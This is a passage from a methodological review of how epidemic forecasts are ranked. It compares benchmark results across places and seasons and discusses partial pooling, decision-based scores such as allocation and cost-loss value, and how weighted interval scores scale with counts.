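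Both tests also treat the 40 datasets as independent evidence, although 21 of them are about COVID-19. One of these covers 30 European countries, several of which also have datasets of their own. If m datasets have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Panja and colleagues give no estimate of ρ, but a correlation of just 0.16 would make the 21 COVID-19 datasets worth five, and the whole collection worth 24.

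In a standard test of this kind, the smallest significant gap in average rank between k models on N datasets is

q √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where q is about 3.4 for 15 models at the 5% level. The threshold is 3.4 ranks with 40 independent datasets and 4.4 with 24. Chronos-2's short-term lead on MASE is 3.6 ranks over KAN, 4.0 over random forests and 4.2 over XGBoost. All three leads would be significant with 40 datasets, and none with 24, if the average ranks stayed the same.

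Panja and colleagues have strong evidence that COVID-19 did not decide their ranking, because a foundation model also had the best short-term MASE on 15 of the 19 datasets about other diseases. The foundation models needed no training on the disease they were forecasting. Panja and colleagues ran the other models with default settings and accept that tuning could improve them, but an agency without time to tune might still find the comparison realistic. However, the pretraining data may have included some of the test series, which would make the foundation models look better than they are.

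The benchmark reports only point errors, which is one of its stated limitations. It therefore cannot show whether hospitals can rely on the foundation models to estimate how bad a week might be.

### The same network near the top and at the bottom

Both of the 2026 benchmarks included N-BEATS. Adiga and colleagues found it joint best at one week and close to the best overall. In the short-term test by Panja and colleagues, it had the worst average MASE rank of the 15 models, below even the weak Naive model. N-HiTS, a later version of the same design, was joint first overall in one benchmark and eleventh in the other.

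The two tests differ in their scores, diseases and competitors, but also in how the networks were trained. Adiga and colleagues tuned the networks and trained them on thousands of outbreaks. Panja and colleagues used default settings and trained them on one dataset at a time, sometimes with fewer than 100 time points. Two networks with the same name can evidently forecast very differently. An agency that relies on a broad ranking should therefore adopt the trained system that did well, along with its training data, and not just the same type of model.

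Models trained on many other series, whether past epidemics or unrelated data, do better in both benchmarks. For a new outbreak with no local record, this is the best guidance a broad ranking now offers on which models to try. Neither benchmark has yet shown that such models beat a forecast that repeats last week's number.

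## The case for judging each place and season separately

Method C had the best average skill ratio in the invented example, so a place with no record of its own had good reason to start with it. But the city's health department has a record for dengue, in which B had a skill ratio of 0.75 and C had 0.90. If the department chose C because of its results on influenza and COVID-19 elsewhere, its dengue forecasts would have 20% more error than with B.

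Supporters of separate judgements think most health departments act in one place and one season at a time. An average over other settings is a good guide for such a department only if roughly the same methods perform best everywhere.

The strength of this argument depends on two variances from the previous section. The accuracy gap between two methods varies across settings with variance τ², and local data measure the gap in one setting with error variance σ²/n. A department that relies on a well-measured overall average will typically be wrong about its own gap by τ, while one that relies only on its own record will typically be wrong by σ/√n. The local record is therefore the better guide when σ²/n is smaller than τ².

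### Influenza in ten US regions, 2010 to 2017

Many of the models evaluated before 2025 have since changed or disappeared, but those evaluations include some of the longest records. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, by Reich, Brooks and colleagues, compared 22 models from five institutions over seven seasons. The models mainly forecast the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, nationally and in ten multi-state regions, one to four weeks ahead. The baseline predicted the historical average for the time of year and ignored the current season's data.

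Each score below is roughly the average probability a model gave to the correct value or one close to it, so higher is better. The scores come from a modified log score of the type that Bracher criticised as improper. CU-EKF_SIRS, a mechanistic model, had the best score over all regions for these short-term forecasts.

| | Region 6 (Texas and neighbours) | Region 4 (Southeast) | Region 8 (Mountain states and Dakotas) | Region 1 (New England) |
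|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal-average baseline | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| CU-EKF_SIRS | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Delphi-DeltaDensity1 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| ReichLab-SARIMA2 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The statistical model DeltaDensity1 gave a third more probability to the right values in Region 8, which includes Colorado. Health officials in Colorado would have done much better using it, while officials in Texas would have done worse.

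These differences don't look like pure luck. CU-EKF_SIRS beat DeltaDensity1 in all five regions where the seasonal average scored lowest, and DeltaDensity1 won in the other five. If each model's five wins had fallen at random among the ten regions, a split this clean in either direction would occur about once in 126 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern became visible only after the scores were in. Still, a plausible cause is that initial reports were much less reliable in some regions than in others, and the Columbia University team behind CU-EKF_SIRS supplemented them with Google search data.

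The best model also changed from season to season. Delphi-Stat, a combination of eight statistical models, performed best over all targets and seasons, but ten other models beat it in at least one season. Reich and colleagues warn that seven seasons are a small sample, because all the regions go through largely the same epidemic each year.

### COVID-19 in states, countries and counties

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 27 models' forecasts of weekly deaths with the hub's baseline in 55 US locations over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen of the models did better than the baseline on average, but only the hub's ensemble beat it in every location.

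Average scores can hide large differences between places. The ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for UMass-MechBayes and 0.64 for Karlen-pypm, so an agency reading only these averages would treat the three as nearly equal. But UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm each did worse than the baseline in at least one location, where officials would have done better to assume that next week's deaths would equal last week's. Even the ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the Virgin Islands, compared with 0.4 in New York.

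Cramer and colleagues also found that every model was the most accurate on some individual forecast tasks. This is only weak evidence for judging models locally, because with 17,006 combinations of place, week and horizon, 28 equally good models would each have come first about 600 times by chance. Overconfident models can come first even more often, because a very narrow forecast scores extremely well when it is right. PSI-DRAFT's 95% intervals contained only 34% of outcomes and its relative WIS was 1.51, but many of its forecasts ranked in the top quarter. The ensemble came first less often than any other model.

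*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 29 models and an ensemble in 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. It calculated a relative WIS for each combination of model, country, horizon and target. The median was 0.71 for the ensemble and 1.04 for the individual models, so a typical model did slightly worse than repeating the last count.

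The ensemble was a safe choice, but often not the best one. In forecasts two weeks ahead, it beat every model in 26 countries for deaths but in only 12 for cases. In the other 20 countries, at least one model matched or beat it on cases. Sherratt and colleagues used no formal significance test, so it is unclear whether those local winners were really better. The number of competitors also varied, and beating every model is easier when there are fewer of them. Up to 15 models forecast cases in Germany, while only six forecast deaths in Finland two weeks ahead.

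In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023) at California's health department compared four models, an ensemble and a baseline over the year to February 2022. Each forecast the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in each county. The researchers had to use the absolute error of the medians because the teams reported different quantiles.

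One of the models, Simple Growth, assumes that new cases will keep growing at the latest estimated rate and that a fixed share of patients will stay in hospital for a fixed time. Over two weeks, it came fourth overall but first in twelve counties. The Columbia model was last overall but better than average in the rural counties of Plumas and Inyo. White and colleagues concluded that counties may benefit from considering which models have been most accurate for them in the past.

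Simple Growth came first in 12 of the 48 counties left after White and colleagues excluded those with very small hospitals. That is less impressive given that each of the six forecasts would have come first in about eight counties by chance if all had been equally good. Simple Growth also had less competition in the rural north, where it did particularly well during the Omicron wave, because COVID NearTerm, the model that came first overall, made no forecasts there.

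The California results also show a problem with relying on local rankings, which can change from one wave to the next. In San Diego County, the LEMMA model was the most accurate during the Alpha wave, but COVID NearTerm was the most accurate on more days than any other model during the Delta and Omicron waves. A health department that chose LEMMA for its Alpha results would not have had the leading model during Delta.

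White and colleagues used a random forest to predict which model would forecast best in each county on each date. It was right 66% of the time for two-week forecasts, and its most useful inputs included vaccination coverage, local transmission, population and the mix of variants. This accuracy is less encouraging than it sounds because forecasts published a day apart cover almost the same two weeks, so the same model usually wins both. If training and test days were mixed at random, the forest mainly had to reproduce the winner from nearby days in the same county. Vaccination coverage could have helped because it rises steadily and so indicates the date. A department choosing a model for the next wave needs the forest tested on a wave excluded from its training data.

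### Influenza admissions since 2021

An average across all states can misrepresent how well a forecast does in a typical state. The table gives results for five forecasts of hospital admissions in the 2022–23 season, taken from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. The last column shows the share of places (states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico) in which the forecast did at least as well as the baseline.

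| | Relative WIS over all places | Share of places |
|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 94% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.67 | 87% |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.77 | 100% |
| VTSanghani-ExogModel | 0.98 | 35% |
| UNC_IDD-InfluPaint | 1.05 | 80% |

An agency that kept only models with an overall relative WIS below 1 would keep ExogModel and drop InfluPaint. For a randomly chosen state, that would usually be a mistake, because InfluPaint beat the baseline in four-fifths of places and ExogModel in about a third. Large errors in a few places must have worsened InfluPaint's average. Four models had a better average than the ensemble that season, but none was as reliable across places.

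Model performance also differed between the two seasons. Excluding the ensemble and the baseline itself, 5 of 21 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 11 of 16 did in 2022–23. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had a relative WIS of 1.02 in the first season, slightly worse than the baseline, and ranked first in the second.

The ten models that took part in both seasons finished in nearly the same order each time, which suggests that each season doesn't need its own ranking. Their ranks in the two seasons have a correlation of about 0.83, and only MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH moved by more than two places. All ten improved relative to the baseline, which suggests that the baseline got worse. That would make sense, because national admissions peaked at 26,600 a week in early December 2022 and fell to 3,000 by the end of January, and a forecast that repeats the latest value does badly when counts change so fast. So the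 season strongly affected how many models were worth using, but had much less effect on their order.

Two seasons are a small sample, and a team can change its model without changing the name. The ten-season review by Hines and colleagues, published in June 2026, supports both sides. No type of model was consistently best, so an agency can't simply choose, say, a statistical model every time. But the CDC's ensemble stayed near the top every year, and a team's years of participation predicted its accuracy, which would not have happened if rankings were mostly seasonal luck.

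The link with experience may arise because teams learn from taking part, or because weak teams give up and better ones remain. Following the same teams from year to year would help to separate these explanations. In either case, part of the difference between teams lasts for more than one season, and an agency that looks at each season in isolation ignores that information.

### Recent winters in Europe and the 2025–26 season

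The most recent European evidence again favours a combined forecast, or ensemble. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, launched the RespiCast hub in November 2023 to forecast respiratory illness seen by family doctors and other primary-care services. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025, revised February 2026) covers 26 countries and two winters. In most countries and most weeks, the ensemble beat both the individual models and a forecast that repeated the last value.

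However, the ensemble's prediction intervals were too narrow, particularly in certain countries. If local coverage has been poor, a national agency can keep the ensemble and widen its intervals. This is safer than switching to the model with the best local results, because the agency only has to estimate one number about one forecast. When it chooses among many forecasts, the one that scored best may just have been lucky.

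In England in winter 2024–25, combining models improved hospital forecasts much more for influenza than for COVID-19. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, assessed the UK Health Security Agency's forecasts using a per-person version of the WIS. The agency's influenza ensemble was 58% better than its individual models on average, while its COVID-19 ensemble was only 2% better, even though the agency used several of the same types of model for both diseases. Some of the difference may come from timing, because the agency introduced and dropped models during the winter and some were used only in the easier weeks.

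The 2025–26 season shows why past seasons may be a poor guide. By mid-March 2026, 88% of the subtyped influenza A viruses in the United States were A(H3N2), and nearly all of the H3N2 viruses that laboratories examined more closely belonged to subclade K, according to *Influenza Activity and Estimated Vaccine Effectiveness During the 2025-2026 Influenza Season*. Antibodies from vaccinated people were less effective against this subclade than against the vaccine virus. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak of respiratory disease was within the range predicted in August 2025, but that individual pathogens did not behave as experts had expected.

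Forecasts for a season cannot be scored before it starts, so a judgement of "this season" has to use scores from either earlier seasons or the first weeks of the current one. *Recent scores* (2026), from the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, supports the second approach. It tracks 65 FluSight forecasts with averages over the latest eight weeks, and its record runs to February 2026. Eight weeks can be long enough to notice that a model has broken down, but it is far too short to find the best of 65 models for one state.

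### How many local winners are lucky

The main objection to separate judgements is that each combination of place, disease and season contains very few independent epidemics. One state's influenza season may supply over a hundred forecast tasks, but they all concern the same epidemic.

Suppose 20 methods are equally good everywhere and an evaluator ranks them in 50 independent places. Each method has a 1 in 20 chance of leading in any one place, so it will lead in

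50 × 1/20 = 2.5

places on average. The number of wins follows a binomial distribution:

| Places in which a method leads | Probability | Expected number of methods out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 1 or 2 | 46% | 9.3 |
| 3 or 4 | 36% | 7.1 |
| 5 or more | 10% | 2.1 |

A map of these winners would show about 18 different methods, and two of them would probably lead in five or more places each. Readers might well conclude that the methods had local strengths, although by construction they have none.

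Real places are not independent, which makes the map more misleading. A method that happens to suit this year's wave in Ohio will probably suit it in Michigan and Indiana too. Lucky wins will therefore cluster on the map, and readers will easily think of reasons why a method should work in the Midwest.

The winner's score is misleading too. Suppose that all 20 methods have a true skill ratio of 0.80, and that measurements of each ratio from one season of local data have a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the 20 measured ratios will be about 0.61 on average. The department will think the winner cuts the baseline's error by 39%, but next season the cut will be 20% on average. Testing more methods makes the winner look better even if all the methods are equally good. With 65 methods, the lowest measured ratio would be about 0.57 on average.

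An evaluator can test whether local winners are actually better in their own states by choosing them in one season and scoring them in the next. For each state, the evaluator would compare this season's scores for the method that led locally last season and the method that led nationally. If the local choices score better on average, separate rankings are worth having. The hubs' archives contain the necessary forecasts, although a change to a model between seasons would make the result harder to interpret.

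Ensembles that give more weight to models with good past scores provide an indirect version of this test, and the results conflict. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* reports that in 2017/18 the FluSight Network's ensemble, with weights from past seasons, beat both its own components and the CDC's simple average of all submissions. In Europe, Sherratt and colleagues found that weights based on past accuracy brought no consistent improvement. For forecasts of cases four weeks ahead, the score ratio to the baseline was 0.86 for a weighted median of the models and 0.78 for the unweighted median (lower is better). Past accuracy was probably more informative over several influenza seasons than in a year when Delta and then Omicron changed the epidemic.

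Luck may not explain all local differences. The split between CU-EKF_SIRS and DeltaDensity1 across US regions is hard to attribute to chance. The COVID-19 models that lost to the baseline in some places are also a warning, though an average over several seasons in the same place would be better evidence than one bad wave. But a list of local winners doesn't establish that places need different methods, and most of the hub evaluations offer little more than such a list.

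### Partial pooling

A department does not have to choose between its own record and everyone else's. Partial pooling combines them, giving the local record more weight as it grows. For the accuracy gap between two methods in one place, the estimate is

pooled gap = w × local gap + (1 − w) × overall gap,

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of local seasons. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves each local estimate towards the overall one. The single ranking and separate judgement are its two extremes. If places do not really differ, τ² and w are both zero and every place should use the overall result. If local data are so plentiful that σ²/n is close to zero, w is close to 1 and each place should use its own result.

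For example, method A is 5 points more accurate than method B overall, where a point is 1% of the baseline's score. The true gap varies between states with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one season measures a state's gap with an error of 20 points. In one state, B was 15 points better last season. The weight on this local result is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is

0.2 × (−15) + 0.8 × 5 = +1.

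The state should stay with A, though the margin is small. If B's lead still averaged 15 points after four seasons, the weight would rise to 0.5 and the estimate would be −5, so the state should switch to B.

Under the same assumptions, the typical error of each approach, in points, would be:

| Local seasons | Weight on local record | Local record only | Overall average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
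| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |

Partial pooling has the smallest error in every row. The local record's error falls to that of the overall average only after four seasons. FluSight has forecast hospital admissions only since the 2021–22 season, so states belong in the rows near the top of this table if the assumed variances are about right.

The variances have to be estimated from data. In the example, the measured gaps in 50 states after one season would have a variance of about 500, of which 400 is noise and 100 is real variation. An evaluator can estimate the noise from how much a state's gap changes between seasons, then subtract it. Treating 30 weekly forecasts from one season as 30 independent pieces of evidence would make the noise seem much smaller than it is. That would put w too close to 1, and the department would again trust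 models that had won by luck.

Because states share waves, a method can be lucky in every state in the same season. That luck goes into the overall gap rather than the differences between states, and the gap then looks very precise because it is similar in all 50 states. The formula treats the overall gap as known, so the gap should be estimated from several seasons, or the calculation should include its uncertainty.

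Forecasters in England already use partial pooling inside their models. Kennedy and colleagues describe an exponential-smoothing model fitted separately to each local health area, and other models fitted to all areas jointly. Several of the joint models include random effects, which are local adjustments that shrink towards zero during fitting unless the data support them.

Kennedy and colleagues also used random effects to analyse the scores of different combinations of models. Their equation for the expected log score of combination r at geographical level l (nation, region or local area) in week t is

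s(t) + s_r(t) + s_l(t) + α_r + β_l.

The s terms are smooth curves over time, and α_r and β_l are the random effects. The equation can identify combinations that are good in general and levels that are hard to forecast. But no term depends on both r and l, so the equation assumes that a combination's advantage in a given week is the same at every level. Testing whether different areas need different combinations would require an effect for each pair of combination and area, shrunk towards zero.

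Partial pooling reduces the average error over all places, but it pulls the estimates for truly unusual places towards an average that does not apply to them. For a territory with influenza all year round, it could favour a method built for sharp winter peaks, and correcting this would take many seasons of data. One remedy is to pool each place with similar ones. In the influenza data from 2010 to 2017, a region where the seasonal average forecast poorly could be pooled with the other four such regions, where CU-EKF_SIRS also beat DeltaDensity1. The evaluator should define the groups before looking at the scores, since choosing them afterwards can make a method that won by chance in a few places look like the best one for a whole group.

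## The case for judging forecasts by the decisions they improve

Partial pooling helps a department estimate how much more accurate one method is than another in its area, but it doesn't show whether the extra accuracy would change what the department does. A hospital deciding whether to open a spare ward needs to know if admissions will exceed its beds. If two forecasts would both lead it to open the ward, the hospital gains nothing from the more accurate one.

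Supporters of the third view therefore work out what an agency would have done with each forecast and score the forecast by the result. They also criticize general scores such as the weighted interval score (WIS). *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* points out that a forecast repeating past values can get a reasonably good WIS over short horizons, because sudden changes are rare, even though it gives health authorities little information.

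### Dividing a fixed supply

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, built a score around a planner who has to divide a fixed supply, such as beds or ventilators, among several places before the patients arrive.

1. The planner takes the forecast's probability distribution for each place and finds the split with the lowest expected unmet need.
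2. Once the outcomes are in, the evaluator adds up the unmet need in all the places.
3. The evaluator subtracts the unmet need that would have remained even with perfect foresight.

If place i receives x_i units and needs y_i, and the total supply is K, then

allocation score = Σ max(0, y_i − x_i) − max(0, Σ y_i − K).

The best possible score is 0. Suppose a planner with 100 beds gives 70 to city A and 30 to city B, but A needs 40 and B needs 80. City B is 50 beds short. Total demand is 120, so even the best split leaves 20 patients without a bed. The score is 50 − 20 = 30, which is also the number of empty beds in A.

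The split of 70 and 30 comes from the full distributions. Moving a bed from A to B reduces expected unmet need whenever B is more likely than A to run out. The planner should therefore keep moving beds until both cities have the same probability of having enough. Each city then gets the same quantile of its own distribution, at the level τ where the quantiles add up to the supply:

F_A⁻¹(τ) + F_B⁻¹(τ) = K.

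For example, the forecast might give each city an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a mean of 70 in A and 30 in B. The quantile at level τ is −ln(1 − τ) times the mean, so the two quantiles add up to 100 when τ is about 0.63. Each city then has about a 63% chance of having enough beds.

The spread of a forecast matters as well as its centre. Suppose the forecast of beds needed in each city is a normal distribution with a mean of 50, but the standard deviation is 20 in A and 5 in B. With 120 beds, the best split is 66 for A and 54 for B, because A might need many more than 50. With 80 beds, it is 34 for A and 46 for B, because beds sent to B are more certain to be used.

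The score is proper because the planner always chooses the best split according to the forecast. Forecasters who report what they believe therefore get the split they expect to leave the least unmet need, and a false report can at best produce one they expect to be equally good. The amount subtracted in the third step doesn't depend on the forecast, so it doesn't change this incentive.

However, the score is not strictly proper. If the exponential forecast had means of 140 and 60, the planner would still split 100 beds into 70 and 30, and the score would be the same. The allocation score measures whether a forecast gets the relative needs of different places right, so a forecast with a perfect score could still badly mislead someone deciding how many beds to buy.

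### Admissions during the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues tried the score on forecasts submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the winter of 2021–22. They imagined dividing 15,000 units of a medical resource among the 50 states and Washington DC two weeks ahead, with each new patient on a given day needing one unit. For comparison, they also divided the supply in proportion to population, which requires no forecast. Lower values are better in every column.

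| | Allocation score, 3 January | Mean WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | Mean WIS, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| Split by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| Hub baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |

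For 3 January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. In many states, its forecasts were closer to the outcome than CU-select's, but allocating resources by them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which hurt its WIS, but they reflected the states' relative needs more accurately.

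Gerding and colleagues conclude that the two rankings can differ substantially, as they do in this one week, when the ten models' ranks have a correlation of only about 0.33. Over 13 weeks, the correlation is about 0.83 for the nine models with complete forecasts, and both scores have the same top four models. An agency choosing a model for a whole winter would have made a similar shortlist with either score.

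The comparison with the population split may be more useful to an agency. The hub's ensemble was the only model to beat the split over the 13 weeks, by 75 patients on an average day, or 0.5% of the supply. An agency could not make this comparison with the WIS, because a split by population is not a forecast and has no WIS.

These results depend heavily on the figure of 15,000. When supply is far below or far above need, how it is split hardly matters, so every model scores well. In early December and late February, the models' average score was below 100. The 13-week average therefore mostly reflects the few weeks when admissions were near 15,000.

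The test also has a technical flaw, which Gerding and colleagues acknowledge. Teams had submitted only 23 quantiles, so the researchers had to fill in the rest of each distribution, and a team's real distribution might have implied a different split. This makes the score improper when evaluators apply it after the forecasts are submitted. A hub could avoid this by announcing the supply in advance and asking teams to submit their splits.

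### Peaks, onsets and severe seasons

Hospitals also plan around the shape of a whole season. Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, ranked influenza forecasts by how well they predicted features such as the size and week of the peak, the week the season starts and the week cases begin to rise sharply. They also included the number of weeks above a threshold, which hospitals can use to estimate how long an epidemic will strain their resources. An early forecast of the sharp rise gives authorities time to alert the public.

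They ranked the methods on each feature under several error measures and averaged the ranks. A user can then average these ranks across features, giving more weight to the features that matter most for their plans. No method was best on every feature, and even for a single feature the ranking changed with the error measure. The evidence is limited because all six methods were versions of one mechanistic model and the test covered one season in ten US regions. Averaging ranks also hides the size of the errors, since a method can lose one place whether it gets the peak wrong by a day's worth of admissions or a month's.

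Evaluators usually can't work out a peak forecast from separate weekly forecasts. Suppose each of two weeks has a 50% chance of 100 admissions and a 50% chance of 20. The chance that the peak reaches 100 is 50% if the two weeks always have the same number of admissions and 75% if they are independent. A hub that wants to score peak forecasts has to ask for them directly or collect simulated paths for the whole season.

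A peak forecast still needs a decision attached to it before anyone can say what an error costs. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, supplied one by borrowing a method from meteorology. An agency can prepare for a severe influenza season at a cost C, for example by expanding vaccination. If it doesn't prepare and the season is severe, it suffers a larger loss L. It should prepare when the forecast probability of a severe season exceeds C/L. The forecast's value score is

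(E_b − E_f) / (E_b − E_p),

where E_f is the average expense of acting on the forecast, E_b is the expense of acting on the historical frequency of severe seasons, and E_p is the expense with perfect foresight. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the agency would have done better with the historical frequency.

Gerlee and colleagues applied this to seven forecasts of peak influenza-like illness, each made at the start of a season. Only the 2017–18 season was severe. The CU-BMA model put the probability of a severe season at 54.5% for 2017–18, 38.5% for 2015–16 and no more than 10% for any other season. If C is 20% of L, an agency following CU-BMA would have prepared twice and spent 0.4L. An agency relying on the historical frequency of 32% would have prepared all seven times and spent 1.4L. With perfect foresight, it would have prepared once and spent 0.2L. CU-BMA's value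 score is therefore (1.4 − 0.4)/(1.4 − 0.2) = 0.83.

CU-BMA also had the highest average value over all the cost-loss ratios tested, at 0.47, although it ranked second to last among these models on the modified log score that FluSight used. The model with the best log score had an average value of −0.10. This reversal depends on a single severe season. The historical frequency was also a weak baseline, since only one season in seven was severe. At the same cost-loss ratio, a forecaster who always reported no risk would have cost the agency L once, less than 1.4L, for a value score of 0.33.

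### Many decisions and unknown costs

Agencies make many decisions, and a score designed for one can mislead them about another. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Economic Value of Forecast* (Blomster, 2026), a master's thesis that Gerlee supervised, applied the same method to smaller, more frequent events. The agency had to decide whether to prepare for a given percentage rise in influenza-like illness within one to four weeks. CU-BMA, which had been the best model for severe seasons, mostly did worse than historical frequencies. Versions of ReichLab-KCDE, which had an average value of −0.24 in the severe-season test, were among the best.

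Blomster also found that rankings by value and by accuracy mostly agreed, whether accuracy was measured by absolute error, the WIS or the log score. This test used far more forecasts than the seven in the severe-season study, so it is better evidence of how the two kinds of ranking usually compare. *From metric to action* reports a similarly mixed result for COVID-19 cases, with ensembles often giving decision-makers the most value, but not for every decision-maker, event, place and time.

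Agencies also seldom know the numbers these scores require. Gerlee and colleagues accept that nobody can find an exact cost-loss ratio for a severe influenza season, because the loss includes hospital bills, missed work and lasting damage to health. Averaging the value score over all ratios is a poor substitute, because the score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few very negative scores at low ratios can dominate the average.

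The allocation score has a similar difficulty when the supply is unknown. Gerding and colleagues suggest averaging it over a range of possible supplies, but someone still has to choose the range. In the forecasts for 3 January, USC-SI_kJalpha ranked third of ten models with a supply of 15,000 and seventh when the score was averaged with equal weight over supplies from 200 to 60,000.

Some decisions don't fit the allocation score. It assumes the resource cannot change how many people fall ill, which rules out vaccines. It counts every unmet need equally and ignores fairness between places. It also assumes the planner does exactly what the forecast implies, whereas real planners combine forecasts with other information and their own judgement. *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* describes how a forecast can make people more confident without improving their decisions.

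A score can mention usefulness without following from a decision, and it may then lose propriety. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, divided a forecast's error by the largest error a hospital could absorb, written δ, and capped the result at 1. For a point forecast x and outcome y, the score is

min(|x − y| / δ, 1).

In a test on 42 Maryland hospitals, δ grew with the horizon because a hospital has more time to correct its plans. Forecasts 14 days ahead therefore generally scored better than those two days ahead, even though they were more uncertain. This is easy for a hospital manager to understand, but forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by reporting a number other than their median. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of 10 patients, a 30% chance of 50 and a 30% chance of 60. With δ = 5, they would expect a better score by reporting 10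 than by reporting their median of 50. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend the score for evaluating past forecasts and warn against using it in competitions.

### The weights inside a general score

Supporters of decision-based scores can reply that the WIS also assumes certain costs, although evaluators rarely state them. Suppose a hospital buys beds at a cost C each and suffers a loss L for each patient without one. An extra bed is worth buying if the probability of needing it times L exceeds C, so the hospital should buy enough beds to match the 1 − C/L quantile of forecast demand. If L is 20 times C, that is the 95% quantile.

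Gerding and colleagues explain that this purchase decision leads to a proper score for a single quantile, and the WIS is an average of such scores. When the WIS uses 23 equally weighted quantiles, 11 are below the median and suit buyers for whom a shortage costs less than twice as much as a bed. Only three are at the 95% level or above. Bracher and colleagues chose equal weights to approximate the CRPS and did not base them on what shortages cost hospitals.

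The WIS also treats overprediction and underprediction alike, though many agencies would not. Gerlee and colleagues prove that, if outcomes and forecasts both follow normal distributions, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount have the same expected WIS. But suppose a severe season has a true probability of 30%, preparing costs $100,000 and being unprepared for a severe season costs $1 million. If only the high forecast leads the agency to prepare, it saves an expected $200,000 compared with the low one.

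This reply shows that a general score is not neutral, but the practical objections remain. A hub serves hundreds of agencies with different costs, and averaging over many possible buyers is reasonable when the hub can't ask each agency about its own. Existing comparisons suggest that the WIS will usually identify a good shortlist. An agency with a specific decision and a rough idea of its costs should then use them to rescore that shortlist.

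Yes-or-no decisions are a practical place to start. Bilinski (2025) gives the examples of cancelling elective surgery in a respiratory outbreak and starting an mpox vaccination programme. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people in 46 countries and interviewed 13 for *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*. They found that forecasts were easiest to act on when they supported yes-or-no or scenario-based choices and came with expert interpretation.

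Hubs already have the data needed to judge forecasts for purchasing decisions. They could publish each model's score at every quantile level alongside the WIS. A hospital for which being one bed short costs 20 times as much as buying a bed could then look up the scores at the 95% level.

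## How to score large and small places together

A hub has to combine errors from places of very different sizes. The absolute error and the weighted interval score (WIS) are in units such as cases or admissions, so they grow with the counts. An average over all places therefore mostly reflects the large places and the weeks around an epidemic's peak.

Suppose the outcome is 10,000 cases in a large place and 100 in a small one. Method X forecasts 10,500 and 150, so it is 5% too high in the large place and 50% too high in the small one. Method Y forecasts 11,000 and 105, so it is 10% too high in the large place and 5% too high in the small one. X has the lower total absolute error, 550 against 1,005, and would still have the lower total if Y's forecast for the small place were perfect. Log error is the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. Y has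 the lower total log error, 0.14 against 0.45.

### How strongly scores grow with counts

Even a perfect forecaster gets worse scores in larger places. If the true distribution of outcomes is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, a forecaster who reports exactly that distribution has an expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of about σ/√π, or 0.56σ, and σ is nearly always larger where counts are larger.

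Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, measured this growth in the European COVID-19 hub. They fitted the equation

WIS = constant × (forecast median)^β

and found a β between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on the horizon and on whether the target was cases or deaths. For cases two weeks ahead it was 0.88. A country with 100 times as many cases therefore had a WIS about 57 times as high, and it counted about 57 times as much in the average.

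Bracher and colleagues think this weighting is right. In their view, forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 die, although both forecasts are half the outcome. This argument is convincing for a national agency that wants to know how many deaths or admissions its forecasts missed. It is less convincing for early warning, because a method can miss the start of every wave, when counts are low, with little effect on its overall score.

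Weighting by size also wastes evidence about which method is better. If two places are equally informative about a method's relative accuracy, an average with weights of 57 and 1 is worth

(57 + 1)² / (57² + 1²) = 1.04

places. A ranking over many places is supposed to reduce luck, and it does so much less when a few large places determine the average.

### Rates, scaled errors and square roots

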